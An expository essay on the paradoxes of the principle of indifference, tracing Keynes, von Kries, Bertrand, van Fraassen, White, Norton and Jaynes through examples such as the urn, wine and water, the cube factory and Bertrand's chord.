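# Paradoxes of the Principle of Indifference: Bertrand, von Kries and van Fraassen

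## The principle of indifference and its dependence on how cases are divided

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities get equal probability when a person has no reason to favor one over another. It goes back to the beginnings of the mathematical theory of probability, and textbooks rely on it for coins, cards and dice. Since the nineteenth century, critics have shown that it yields contradictions, because the probabilities change with how the possibilities are listed.

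A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is the set of credences a person holds before taking some evidence into account. A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true, so the credences in them add up to 1. The possible throws of a die can be partitioned into the six faces, or into "six" and "not six".

In a book published in 1713, Jacob Bernoulli argued that every ball in an urn is equally likely to be drawn because there is no reason why one should come out more readily than another. A century later, Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases, meaning cases we are equally undecided about. According to *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the rule, the German physiologist Johannes von Kries was the first to state it as a principle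 in its own right, in 1886. He called it the "principle of insufficient reason" and rejected it. The economist John Maynard Keynes found that name clumsy and renamed it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). As he formulated it, alternatives are equally probable, relative to what we know, when nothing we know favours any of them over the rest.

Suppose someone knows only that a die has six faces. She has no reason to expect one face rather than another, so her six credences are equal. Since they sum to 1, each is 1/6, and an even number gets 1/2. But if she starts by dividing the cases into "six" and "not six", she may feel she has no reason to prefer either, and then a six gets 1/2. The obvious reply is that "not six" combines five faces, each of them just like the six. In his repair of the principle, Keynes tried to turn that reply into a rule.

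### Red books and the British Isles

Keynes considers a book whose colour we know nothing about. It is either red or not red, and we have no reason to prefer one to the other, so "This book is red" gets a credence of 1/2. By the same reasoning, "This book is black" and "This book is blue" each get 1/2. The three credences add up to 3/2, but they should total at most 1 because the book cannot be more than one of these colours.

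Keynes rejects the defence that we do have evidence here because we know that colours exclude one another. He answers that this is knowledge about colours, not about the book, and that a principle for people who know nothing about either would have no practical use. Counting the rival colours does not help the defence either, because every proposition is incompatible with infinitely many others. Keynes also argues that if "A is red" and "A is a red book" each have probability 1/2, then the probability that A is a book, given that it is red, is 1/2 divided by 1/2, or 1, so anything red must be a book.

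His other well-known example concerns a man who lives in Great Britain, Ireland or France. We know nothing about the areas or populations of these places. If we count three alternatives, each gets a probability of 1/3, so the British Isles, which comprise Great Britain and Ireland, get 2/3. If we count only two, the British Isles and France, the British Isles get 1/2. Keynes thinks that knowing the British Isles have two named parts is no reason to think more people live there. He seems right, because naming part of a region does not change how many people live in it.

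### Two cards and an urn

Most people feel that the finer partition is the right one for the die, and perhaps for the countries. An example that Keynes takes from von Kries is harder, because two partitions have each had serious defenders. Two cards from different packs lie face down. Someone turns one over and it is black. How probable is it that the other is black too?

Suppose two cards are each equally likely to be black or red, independently of each other. The four cases (black-black, black-red, red-black, red-red) then have probability 1/4 each. If the first card is black, black-black and black-red remain and are equally probable, so the probability that the second card is also black is 1/2. Suppose instead that the three colour combinations (both black, both red, one of each) are equally likely. The first card is certain to be black if both are, and it is black half the time if the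 pair is mixed. The probability of a black first card is therefore 1/3 from the black pair and 1/6 from the mixed pair, so the probability that the second card is also black is 2/3.

With real packs people have a good reason to say 1/2, since they know that half of each pack is black and that the packs have nothing to do with each other. An urn of unknown composition takes that knowledge away. Let it hold N balls, each black or white. The *colouring prior* gives equal probability to each of the 2^N ways of colouring the individual balls. The *proportion prior* gives equal probability to each possible number of black balls, from 0 to N. For an urn of four balls they look like this:

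| Black balls in the urn | Ways of colouring | Colouring prior | Proportion prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Now someone draws balls at random, one at a time and without replacement, and the first n are all black. Under the colouring prior, the colours of the balls are independent, so the next ball is black with probability 1/2, whatever n is. Under the proportion prior, a sample of n balls is equally likely to contain any number of black balls from 0 to n. The first n balls are therefore all black with probability 1/(n+1), and the first n+1 with probability 1/(n+2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability that the next ball is black, (n+1)/(n+2). After three black balls from the urn of four, the last ball is black with probability 1/2 under the colouring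 prior and 4/5 under the proportion prior.

Putting the balls back changes these figures a little, because the same ball may be drawn twice. After one black draw from the urn of four, the colouring prior gives a probability of 5/8 that the next ball is black, because there is a 1/4 chance of drawing the same ball again and otherwise the probability is 1/2. The proportion prior gives 3/4 instead of 2/3. For an urn of N balls, the two probabilities are 1/2 + 1/(2N) and 2/3 + 1/(3N), so the effect of putting the balls back approaches zero as N grows.

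Laplace's own result belongs to the limiting case, in which an unknown chance p can take any value between 0 and 1. Zabell (1989) gives the assumptions: the trials are independent, and all values of p are equally likely beforehand. After r successes in m trials, the probability of a success on the next one is

∫ p^(r+1) (1−p)^(m−r) dp / ∫ p^r (1−p)^(m−r) dp = (r+1)/(m+2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession, and an unbroken run of n successes turns it into (n+1)/(n+2). The trials are independent only for a fixed p. For somebody who does not know p, each success is evidence that p is high and so raises the probability of the next. Laplace used the rule to compute the probability of another sunrise from the record of past ones, treating individual sunrises, as Norton points out, as independent events.

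The choice of prior can determine whether past cases affect predictions. After 98 successes in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next success a probability of 0.99. If every sequence of outcomes is equally probable, which is the colouring prior in another setting, the probability is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after a million successes. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson identifies the Laplacean assignment with the view that past cases support predictions about the next one, and equal weight on sequences with the sceptic's denial of this. So anyone who appeals to the principle of indifference to justify learning from experience has already settled, by choosing a partition, whether past cases support predictions.

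### Keynes's rule of indivisible alternatives

Keynes thinks the contradictions arise when we treat alternatives as equally probable although they contain, or may contain, different numbers of more elementary ones. He therefore requires our relevant evidence to be symmetrical, so that anything relevant we know about one alternative has a counterpart in what we know about the other. He accepts that deciding what is relevant takes judgement. The difference between black and white balls is normally no reason to expect one colour rather than the other, but it becomes a reason if we are drawing the balls with a magnet and know that the black ones are iron and the white ones tin.

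He also adds a formal condition. The principle does not apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that either can be split into two further alternatives that are mutually exclusive, both possible on the evidence, and of the same form as the original pair. Alternatives have the same form if they share a predicate and differ only in the term that fills it, such as x in "the man lives in x". Without the same-form requirement, the principle would never apply, since any proposition can be split into "this, and it is Tuesday" and "this, and it is not Tuesday".

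The principle now assigns no numerical probability to the book's being red. "Not red" covers black, blue and indefinitely many other colours, so the principle does not apply to the pair "red" and "not red". Keynes could accept this because he held that many probabilities have no numerical value.

In the countries example, "he lives in the British Isles" splits into "he lives in Great Britain" and "he lives in Ireland", which have the same form. This rules out the two-way partition and leaves a probability of 1/3 for each country and 2/3 for the British Isles. Keynes adds that this requires defining "country" so that no country includes two others. I doubt this condition is enough to justify the result.

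England, Scotland and Wales are also called countries in ordinary speech, and counting them separately gives the British Isles a probability of 4/5. Keynes's rule determines the answer once someone has chosen the predicate, but ignorance about where people live does not determine that choice.

For the urn, the requirement that our evidence be symmetrical favours the colouring prior. In an urn of four balls, there are six ways for half to be black and four ways for a quarter to be black. We know this and it is relevant, so our evidence about the two proportions is not symmetrical. Strictly, this result follows from the symmetry requirement rather than the condition about splitting, because "balls A and B are black" does not have the form "the proportion is x". Keynes regarded the condition about splitting as merely making explicit what the symmetry requirement already contained.

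The arithmetic above shows that the rule selects the prior under which the draws provide no information about the balls still in the urn. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that indifference would supply a starting point for learning. It did not trouble Keynes, who wanted to overturn what he called "some famous conclusions of Laplace's school" and dealt with analogy and induction separately, later in the book.

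Michael Huemer proposed a different repair in 2009. He applies the principle at whatever level is most basic in the order of explanation, where causes come before effects. If a process has some objective chance of producing a given outcome, that chance explains the outcomes, so the uniform distribution belongs on the chance, and Laplace's rule follows. Smithson objects that this assumes the chance stays the same over time. On a rival hypothesis, the chance is constant up to the latest observation and zero from then on. Past successes fit both hypotheses equally well. If both start with equal probability, the probability of another success tends to 1/2 as the run grows. The dispute over how to divide the cases therefore recurs among hypotheses about the chance.

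### Von Kries's theory of ranges

Von Kries drew a more radical lesson from such examples. In *Principles of the Probability Calculus* (1886, translated into English by Keith Niall in 2023), he dispensed with the principle of indifference and based numerical probabilities on *Spielräume*, or ranges. The range of an outcome is the room that the laws of nature leave for it, and its probability is the size of that range relative to the whole. In Keynes's summary, the ranges must be "indifferent" (we have no reason to prefer one), "comparable" (they are equal in extent) and "original" (they do not derive from other ranges). The countries fail the second condition for someone who knows nothing about populations, because it requires knowing that France and Great Britain are equal in the relevant respect, not just being unaware of any inequality.

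Rosenthal (2016), in *Johannes von Kries's Range Conception, the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, explains von Kries's positive theory through a simple game. A player pushes a ball down a long, smooth channel marked with narrow black and white stripes of equal width, and it comes to rest on one of them. Von Kries puts the probability of black at 1/2, assuming only that neighbouring stripes are almost equally likely. He does not apply indifference to the colours or to the stripes, and there is every reason to think that the 500th stripe and the 10,000th are not equally likely. If the probabilities rise to a single peak along the channel and then fall, the totals for black and white differ by at most the probability of the most likely stripe. So if no stripe has more than one chance in a hundred, the probability of black lies between 0.495 and 0.505, wherever the peak is.

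The requirement that ranges be original means tracing outcomes back to earlier causes. For a loaded die, *Probability, Logic and Objectivity* (2015) describes tracing the throw back to its initial states until going further back no longer changes the proportions, then taking the fraction of those states that lead to a six. Rosenthal's example is a carnival wheel on which the black segments are twice as wide as the red. Red comes up considerably more often than the 1/3 one would expect from the widths, because it is mostly the pins on the borders between segments that stop the wheel. The relevant range is therefore that of initial speeds.

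On this view, the correct prior for the urn depends on how somebody filled it. If she tossed a fair coin for each ball, the colouring prior is correct. If she drew the number of black balls from a fair lottery over 0 to N, the proportion prior is correct. A person who has no idea how she did it has no numerical probability to state. Von Kries accepted such gaps even in his own profession, denying that medical statistics give a definite probability for the course of a disease in a particular patient, because they average over people who differ in ways that matter.

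The theory still needs an assumption of equal possibility, namely that neighbouring stripes are about equally likely. Rosenthal calls this assumption innocent compared with the uses Laplace's followers made of theirs. The philosopher and psychologist Carl Stumpf criticised the theory in an 1892 lecture. He held that probability measures rational expectation, so we should use causal knowledge where we have it, but cases can be equally possible without any physical equality between them. Keynes likewise complained that the theory was biased towards physics where the subject called for logic. He wanted a criterion that would also cover propositions with no mechanism behind them, but his own requires indivisible alternatives, which a continuous quantity does not have because every interval contains smaller ones.

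## Density, wine and water, and the cube factory

We can count the cases in the examples of the die, the countries and the urn. A quantity such as a length or a weight can take any value in a range, so there are no separate cases to count. People instead apply the principle of indifference by giving equal probability to intervals of equal length, which produces a uniform distribution. If all we know about a parcel is that it weighs at most 10 kilograms, each one-kilogram interval gets a probability of 1/10. But we can usually describe the same quantity on several scales, and intervals that are equal on one scale are often unequal on another.

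### Changing the scale

Suppose y = g(x), where g always rises or always falls, so that each value of x has its own value of y. Describing the possibilities by y instead of x is called a reparametrization. It doesn't add or remove any possibilities.

A distribution over x has a probability density p(x), which means that x falls in a very short interval of length dx with probability p(x)·dx. Whenever x lies in that interval, y lies in a matching interval of length dy. The two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they must have the same probability. The probability density over y is therefore

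p(y) = p(x) · |dx/dy|.

The factor |dx/dy| is the stretch of x that corresponds to one unit of y. If x has a uniform distribution, a unit of y that covers a longer stretch of x has more probability, so p(y) is constant only if |dx/dy| is the same everywhere. That happens only when g is linear, as with y = a + bx. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, so a distribution that is uniform in one is uniform in the other. Squares, cubes and reciprocals are not linear, so a distribution that is uniform in x is not uniform in x², x³ or 1/x.

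Keynes states the conflict without calculus. If x lies between a and b, the principle gives a probability of (d − c)/(b − a) that x lies between c and d. Applied to f(x), the principle gives (f(d) − f(c))/(f(b) − f(a)) for the same event. The two fractions should be equal, but in general they are not. He also observes that however unevenly we divide the range, we can choose an f that makes the parts equally probable.

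### Von Kries on volume and density

Keynes takes an example from von Kries in which we know only that a substance's specific volume, its volume per unit mass, lies between 1 and 3. If the specific volume is uniformly distributed, the probability that it is at most 2 is 1/2.

The density of the substance is the reciprocal of its specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. A specific volume of at most 2 means a density of at least 1/2. The interval from 1/2 to 1 has length 1/2, and the full range has length 2/3, so if density has the uniform distribution, the probability is 3/4.

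The difference comes from converting between specific volume v and density d. A uniform distribution over v has p(v) = 1/2, and since v = 1/d, |dv/dd| = 1/d². So p(d) = 1/(2d²), which is 1/2 at d = 1 and 9/2 at d = 1/3. Someone who claims to be indifferent about specific volume therefore considers a density very near 1/3 nine times as probable as one very near 1.

Keynes thought there was no reason to prefer one scale to the other. He argued that substances can be ordered from most to least dense without there being any fact about whether one step in that order is as large as another. Specific volume and density are two conventions for assigning numbers to the order, and physicists can use either. Equal differences between the numbers therefore need not correspond to equal differences in the quality they measure.

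In 1892 Nitsche, a critic of von Kries, proposed counting the smallest intervals that anyone can physically distinguish. Keynes replied that this might be the right procedure, but that it does not follow from the principle of indifference, and that someone who does not know how many such intervals there are can still apply the principle to volume as before. He also suspected that the count would be just another convention of measurement. That seems right, since an instrument accurate to a fixed volume would divide the range from 1 to 3 differently from one accurate to a fixed percentage.

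Keynes's own rule of indivisible alternatives gives no answer here, since a range of volumes can always be divided further. For a point on a line of known length, he avoided this problem by dividing the line into m equal intervals and treating "the point lies in the r-th interval" as the alternative. This method does not work for volume and density, because there is no agreed unit that would make two ranges equal.

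### Wine and water

A glass holds a mixture of wine and water, with at most three times as much of one as of the other, so the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. If that ratio is uniformly distributed, the probability that it is at most 2 is (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) = 5/8. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and it is at least 1/2 exactly when the ratio of wine to water is at most 2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed instead, the probability of the same event is (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3) = 15/16.

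Writers usually credit the problem to the mathematician Richard von Mises, who published it in 1928. But von Kries had printed the same reciprocal puzzle in 1886, so von Mises can be credited only with the choice of liquids. Von Mises also used a different range. Norton (2008) notes in *Ignorance and Indifference* that von Mises's ratio ran from 1:1 to 2:1, so the inverse ran from 1/2 to 1 and the two descriptions were not mirror images.

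Norton lets the ratio of water to wine run from 1/2 to 2, so swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns one description into the other. Any reason for applying the principle of indifference to one ratio is therefore an equally good reason for applying it to the other. Yet the probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed, and 1/3 if the ratio of wine to water is. A person who knows nothing to distinguish the two liquids can hardly accept either figure. The symmetry also rules out the response one might hope to give for volume and density, that some feature of volume makes it the proper object of indifference.

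Jeffrey Mikkelson proposed a solution in 2004 that does respect the symmetry. In his view, quantities of liquid are basic and ratios are derived from them. If the total quantity is fixed, wine makes up between 1/4 and 3/4 of it. The ratio of wine to water is at most 2 when wine's share is at most 2/3. A uniform distribution over wine's share gives this a probability of (2/3 − 1/4)/(3/4 − 1/4) = 5/6. A uniform distribution over water's share gives the same result, because water's share is 1 minus wine's, which is a linear relation.

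This answer is attractive, and it would be sensible for someone who had to bet on the glass, but it rests on a view about which quantities are fundamental. Someone who does not know how the glass was filled learns nothing about that from being told that ratios are derived quantities.

Starting from quantities of liquid does not settle the matter either, because one still has to decide which quantity to hold fixed. If there is one litre of water and the amount of wine is uniform between 1/3 of a litre and 3 litres, the probability that the ratio of wine to water is at most 2 is 5/8. If there is one litre of wine and the water varies in the same way, the probability is 15/16. One can also let each amount be uniform between zero and one litre, independently of the other, and discard mixtures outside the permitted range. The probability is then 7/8, and this procedure treats the liquids just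 as evenly as Mikkelson's does. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, adds several solutions to Mikkelson's and concludes that it is meaningless to consider a probability apart from the set of possible outcomes in which the event is placed. That is a reasonable claim about probability, but it leaves the principle of indifference with no way to choose the set.

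### The cube factory

The best-known version today comes from Bas van Fraassen's *Indifference* (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. What is the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 centimetre?

By edge length, the favourable cases are 1 out of 2 centimetres, so the probability is 1/2. By the area of a face, they are 1 out of 4 square centimetres, which gives 1/4, and by volume they are 1 out of 8 cubic centimetres, which gives 1/8. The three distributions describe quite different factories, since half the cubes have edges longer than 1 centimetre under the first, about 1.41 under the second, and about 1.59 under the third.

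Mikkelson's reasoning does not extend to the cube factory in any obvious way. If amounts of stuff are basic, the relevant quantity is the volume of iron, but if the machine cuts to a set edge and everything else follows from that, it is length. Both are facts about the factory, and the question was what to believe without knowing such facts.

Many writers have replied that such problems are badly posed because we aren't told which quantity is uniformly distributed. Van Fraassen answers that this reply gives up the principle, which was supposed to supply the missing information. If the problem included that information, we could work out the probability without the principle. He also argues that naive use of the principle violates the idea that made it appealing, which is that like cases should be treated alike. The questions about edges and volumes are the same question in different words,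 yet this use of the principle gives them different answers.

### White's argument about evidential symmetry

Van Fraassen's conclusion depends on the assumption that the principle produces the contradiction. Roger White disputed that assumption in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). Two propositions are evidentially symmetrical when the evidence supports neither more than the other. White reads the principle as the conditional claim that if two propositions are evidentially symmetrical, they should get equal credence. He then derives an absurdity without using this conditional.

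His example is a square that is at most 2 feet wide. We know nothing more about it.

1. The evidence seems to support "the width is at most 1 foot" and "the width is between 1 and 2 feet" equally.
2. It also seems to support each of four areas equally: 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4 square feet.
3. A width of at most 1 foot is the same thing as an area of at most 1 square foot, and a width between 1 and 2 feet is the same thing as an area between 1 and 4. So, from the judgement about widths, the evidence supports an area of 0 to 1 and an area of 1 to 4 equally.
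4. From the judgement about areas, it supports an area of 1 to 2 and an area of 0 to 1 equally.
5. So it supports an area of 1 to 2 and an area of 1 to 4 equally.

This last claim looks plainly false, because the range from 1 to 4 square feet includes the interval from 1 to 2 and two further intervals where the area might also fall. Since the argument does not involve credences, White concludes that at least one of the judgements about widths and areas is mistaken, however natural both seem. The principle that symmetrical propositions deserve equal credence may still be true.

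The argument successfully defends the conditional against the charge of inconsistency, but the conditional is much weaker than the textbook rule. Laplace and his followers thought that a person could tell by reflection when she had no reason to favour one case over another. If White is right, she can reflect carefully on the square, find no reason to favour either width, and be wrong about what her evidence supports. He does not say which of the two judgements is false, and it is hard to see how she could work it out from her evidence. She therefore cannot use the principle to derive a credence about the cubes, even though it is true.

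### Norton's state of complete ignorance

Norton accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd, that a person who is completely ignorant should have the same degree of belief in an area of 1 to 2 as in an area of 1 to 4. Probabilities cannot behave like this, because the probability of the larger interval is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Norton infers that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. He says the principle of indifference is close to a platitude and contradicts itself only when we also require degrees of belief to be additive.

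Norton supports this with a parable about a coded message. The message concerns two outcomes, "land" and "sea", which may occur together or separately, and a code book gives a number to each of the 16 logical combinations. A second book gives each number the negation of its meaning in the first. Someone who is wholly ignorant forms her degrees of belief using the first book, then learns that the second is in use. A number that meant "sea" now means "not sea". Norton argues that, given her ignorance, her degree of belief in what the number stands for should not change. So "sea" and "not sea" get the same degree of belief, and so do "sea but not land" and its negation, "land or not sea".

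Norton adds one assumption, that a proposition never has less support than another proposition that entails it. "Sea but not land" entails "sea", so it has no more support than "sea". "Not sea" entails "land or not sea", so it has no more support than that. Putting these together with the two equalities gives

sea but not land ≤ sea = not sea ≤ land or not sea = sea but not land.

The chain begins and ends with the same degree, so all four propositions have it. Similar steps show that every proposition that is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction has this same degree of ignorance. Norton does not identify it with a probability of zero, because the probabilities in a partition must add up to 1, and because a proposition that starts with probability zero keeps that probability whatever the evidence.

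The view is consistent, and it explains why every attempt to express complete ignorance as a prior has problems. But few people would accept its consequences for the cubes. "The edge is at most 0.01 centimetres" and "the edge is more than 0.01 centimetres" are both uncertain, so complete ignorance gives them the same degree of support, yet most of us would rather bet on the second. Norton can say that anyone with this preference is not completely ignorant, since he thinks equal probabilities are proper only for someone who knows enough to identify the right partition. How to bet then depends entirely on what that further knowledge is.

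### Imprecise credence

White's derivation has a gap if evidence is sometimes incomparable. Keynes had already observed that the principle is plausible only if any two probabilities must be equal unless one is greater. Suppose the evidence for "it rained in Quito on 3 May 1820" and "this fair coin will land heads" is so different in kind that neither claim has better support. There may also be no better-supported claim between the one about Quito and the claim that a coin with a 51 per cent chance of heads will land heads, even though the latter has better support than the claim about the fair coin. So "neither has more support" is not transitive, and the step to White's last line, which assumes that it is, fails. White needs the stronger judgement that the support is exactly equal.

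Imprecise credence can model this by giving a person a set of probability functions instead of one. Her credence in a proposition is the range of values they give it. For a cube with an edge of at most 1 centimetre, she can admit the uniform distributions over length, face area and volume without deciding which quantity is the right one. If she also admits mixtures of the three, her credence that the edge is at most half a centimetre is the whole range from 1/8 to 1/2.

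She does have to decide which quantities to admit. If the distribution is uniform over the edge length raised to the power n, the probability of an edge of at most 1 centimetre is 1/2ⁿ. Length, area and volume are the cases where n is 1, 2 and 3. If she admits every positive n, the range covers everything between 0 and 1. The narrower range is also biased towards longer edges, since every function in the set gives an edge of more than 1 centimetre a probability of at least 1/2, and one gives it 7/8.

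White's main objection to imprecise credence uses a coin. In a version adapted to the cube, a friend knows whether the edge is at most 1 centimetre. She paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you cannot tell heads from tails, then writes "short" on one side and "long" on the other, putting the true word on the heads side. She tosses the coin and it lands with "short" facing up.

Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 1/2, and your credence that the cube was short ranged from 1/8 to 1/2. Now that "short" has come up, you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the cube is short, so the two credences must agree. If a function in your set gives a short cube probability c before the toss, it gives probability c/2 to the cube being short and the coin landing heads, and (1 − c)/2 to the cube being long and the coin landing tails. "Short" comes up in just these two cases,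 so its probability is 1/2, and the probability of heads given "short" is (c/2)/(1/2) = c. Your credence in heads has therefore spread from 1/2 to the range from 1/8 to 1/2. Had "long" come up, it would have spread to the range from 1/2 to 7/8.

White finds this unreasonable. You know that the coin is fair, and you seem to learn nothing about how it landed from seeing a word whose truth you cannot judge. His own example uses a proposition about which you have no idea, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 1. Whichever word comes up, your credence in heads spreads over the same range, so you know before you look that this will happen.

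Defenders of imprecise credence, among them the philosopher James Joyce, accept the spread. The calculation gives them some support. Nobody disputes that a person with a precise credence of 1/8 in a short cube should, on seeing "short", think that the false word has probably come up and lower her credence in heads to 1/8. The word is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in a short cube is exactly 1/2, and defenders of imprecise credence deny that the evidence requires that number. The effect on decisions is still awkward, most plainly in White's own example. Before looking at the coin, a person would gladly accept a bet on heads at slightly better than even odds. Once she has looked, her credence in heads runs from 0 to 1 whichever word she sees. The bet is then favorable according to some of the credence functions in her set and unfavorable according to others, so a cautious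 person may pay to avoid looking.

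## Bertrand's chord and the search for a prior fixed by symmetry

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed the best-known problem of this kind in *Calcul des probabilités*, a book that sources date to 1888 or 1889. He asked how probable it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Many people have tried to solve the problem, partly because the circle's symmetries might single out one answer.

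If the radius is 1, each side of the triangle is √3 long and its midpoint lies 1/2 from the centre. Chords get shorter as they move away from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its own midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre.

Suppose the ends of the chord are equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference. We can turn the triangle so that one corner meets one end of the chord. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if its other end lies on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

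Suppose instead that the chord's distance from the centre is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Distances below 1/2 make up half of that range, so the probability is 1/2.

Or suppose the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle. The midpoints of the longer chords fill a disc of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that none of these answers is false and none is correct, because the question is ill posed. He blamed infinity, complaining that an instruction to choose at random among infinitely many cases does not tell us enough (translated by Shackel in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, 2007).

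Bertrand's paradox also arises for finite sets of chords, as Churchill and Williams (2026) show in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*. If we draw every chord that joins two of 100 evenly spaced points on the circumference, each point is on 99 chords, of which 33 are longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle, so a third of all the chords are longer. If we instead draw 100 evenly spaced radii, mark 100 evenly spaced points along each, and draw the chord that has each point as its midpoint, the inner 50 points on every radius give longer chords, so half of all the chords are longer. The answer still depends on which finite set we choose to represent all chords.

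The rotational symmetry of the circle does not help with that choice. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), the principle of indifference requires only that turning the circle leave the probabilities unchanged, and this is consistent with every answer from 0 to 1. A chord placed in a random direction at 0.4 of the radius from the centre is always longer than a side of the inscribed triangle, while one at 0.6 is always shorter. Mixing the two kinds of chord in different proportions gives any probability from 0 to 1.

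Some philosophers have tried to rule out particular answers. Shackel rejects random midpoints because every diameter has the same midpoint, the centre. A single point has no area, so the method gives the set of all diameters a probability of zero. But this objection would also rule out the other two methods, since a uniformly distributed distance has zero probability of being exactly 0, and a random endpoint has zero probability of falling exactly opposite the other one. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, adds that Bertrand's own question was about the shorter chords, none of which is a diameter. Random midpoints give those a probability of 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for the rest.

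Rowbottom (2013), in *Bertrand's paradox revisited*, objects that none of Bertrand's solutions considers all the chords. The argument from distance, for example, considers only chords parallel to one another. Drory answers that choosing a random direction as well includes the other chords and leaves the three probabilities unchanged. A similar worry led the philosopher Franz Brentano to 1/4 in a manuscript of 1915. When the circle turns, the midpoints of the shorter parallel chords travel on average three times as far as those of the longer ones, so he multiplied the odds for parallel chords, 1:1, by 1:3. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, points out that the same correction changes the odds for random endpoints from 1:2 to 1:6, a probability of 1/7.

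### One question or several

Louis Marinoff argued in 1994 that Bertrand had treated several different questions as one. The question changes depending on whether the procedure for choosing a chord starts from points on the circumference, inside the circle or outside it, and the principle of indifference gives each question a single answer. Marinoff distinguished seven questions and allowed that there might be infinitely many.

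Van Fraassen's answer about the cubes applies here too. The principle was supposed to work without our being told which question someone is asking. Shackel develops this point with the example of someone who asks what Fred weighs when there are several Freds. We can refuse to answer until he picks one, because there is no such thing as the weight of Freds in general. Marinoff has to treat Bertrand's question the same way, but Shackel thinks that random choice in general does make sense, so Bertrand can ask about it without naming a procedure. Shackel compares the question to asking the way to the river bank, which is one question even if there are several routes.

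That comparison is weak because two different probabilities for the same event contradict each other, while two routes to the river do not. Shackel's better argument is that a person who does not know how the chord was chosen is ignorant of one more thing, and the principle is supposed to deal with ignorance.

### When the unit does not matter

The other defence is to show that the question has a single answer. It relies mainly on invariance, meaning that probabilities stay the same under any change that leaves the problem the same. In *Indifference*, van Fraassen imagines a marksman with no skill, whose bullet lands somewhere along a line. The choice of zero point on the line is arbitrary, so shifting a stretch along the line should not change its probability. A measure assigns sizes to sets of possibilities, and length and its multiples are the only measures on a line that such shifts leave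 unchanged. The distribution should therefore be uniform.

A mass or an edge length cannot fall below zero, so we cannot shift it freely, but its unit is still arbitrary. If inches are as good as centimetres, the range from a to b should have the same probability as the range from ka to kb, for any positive k. The measure with this property is log b − log a. It yields the log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100.

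This distribution gives the same probabilities under the reparametrizations that caused the earlier contradictions. If y = xⁿ, then log y = n · log x. The factor n multiplies the size of every interval on the log scale and cancels when we divide by the size of the whole range. An edge between 1 and 3 centimetres is at most 2 with probability log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The face area then lies between 1 and 9 square centimetres and is at most 4 with probability log 4 / log 9, which is the same number. Density is specific volume raised to the power −1, so those two agree as well.

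Symmetry still cannot fix a prior for the original cube factory, because its edges can be arbitrarily short. The ranges from 0.1 to 1 centimetre, from 0.01 to 0.1 and so on would all need the same probability, and since there are infinitely many of them, the total could not be 1. Setting a minimum edge length solves this, but the answer then depends on the minimum. The probability that an edge is at most 1 centimetre is 0.77 if the minimum is 0.1 centimetres and 0.91 if it is 0.001, and it approaches 1 as the minimum approaches zero.

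Van Fraassen reports Peter Milne's objection that the log-uniform method gives conflicting probabilities for wine and water, even though the ratio cannot reach zero. Suppose the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. If the ratio is log-uniform, it is at most 2 with probability log 6 / log 9, or 0.82. The ratio is at most 2 exactly when wine's share of the mixture, which ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, is at most 2/3. If wine's share is log-uniform, the probability of the same event is 0.89. If water's share is log-uniform, it is 0.74, so the method no longer treats the two liquids alike. The conflict arises because converting the ratio to a share means dividing it by one plus itself, and log-uniform distributions are preserved only under multiplication and powers, so adding one breaks the log-uniform form.

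One could reply that invariance under a change of unit applies only to the ratio, because a share has no unit and doubling a share of 2/3 gives an impossible mixture. Van Fraassen would answer that the amount of water in a glass of 10 cubic centimetres has a unit and is proportional to water's share. Even if the reply works, a log-uniform ratio and Mikkelson's uniform share both treat wine and water alike, yet they give different probabilities. For this glass, the log-uniform ratio gives 0.82 and the uniform share gives 0.83, but the difference grows to 0.58 against 0.67 if the ratio can be anything from 1/99 to 99.

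Edwin Jaynes, a physicist and the best-known advocate of using invariance to fix a prior, admitted in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that he did not see how to apply it to wine and water. He suspected that the wine and water problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the invariances at once, but he thought the chord problem was different.

### Jaynes's straws

Invariance has worked well in geometry. In the eighteenth century Buffon calculated that a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart crosses a line with probability 1/π, about 0.32. He assumed uniform distributions over the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line. Van Fraassen shows that we get 1/4 if we replace the angle with how far the needle reaches towards the line. But the problem leaves the direction of the lines open. If we rotate them, a uniform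 distribution over angles stays uniform, while a uniform distribution over reach does not. Invariance under rotation therefore selects 1/π, which agrees with experiments.

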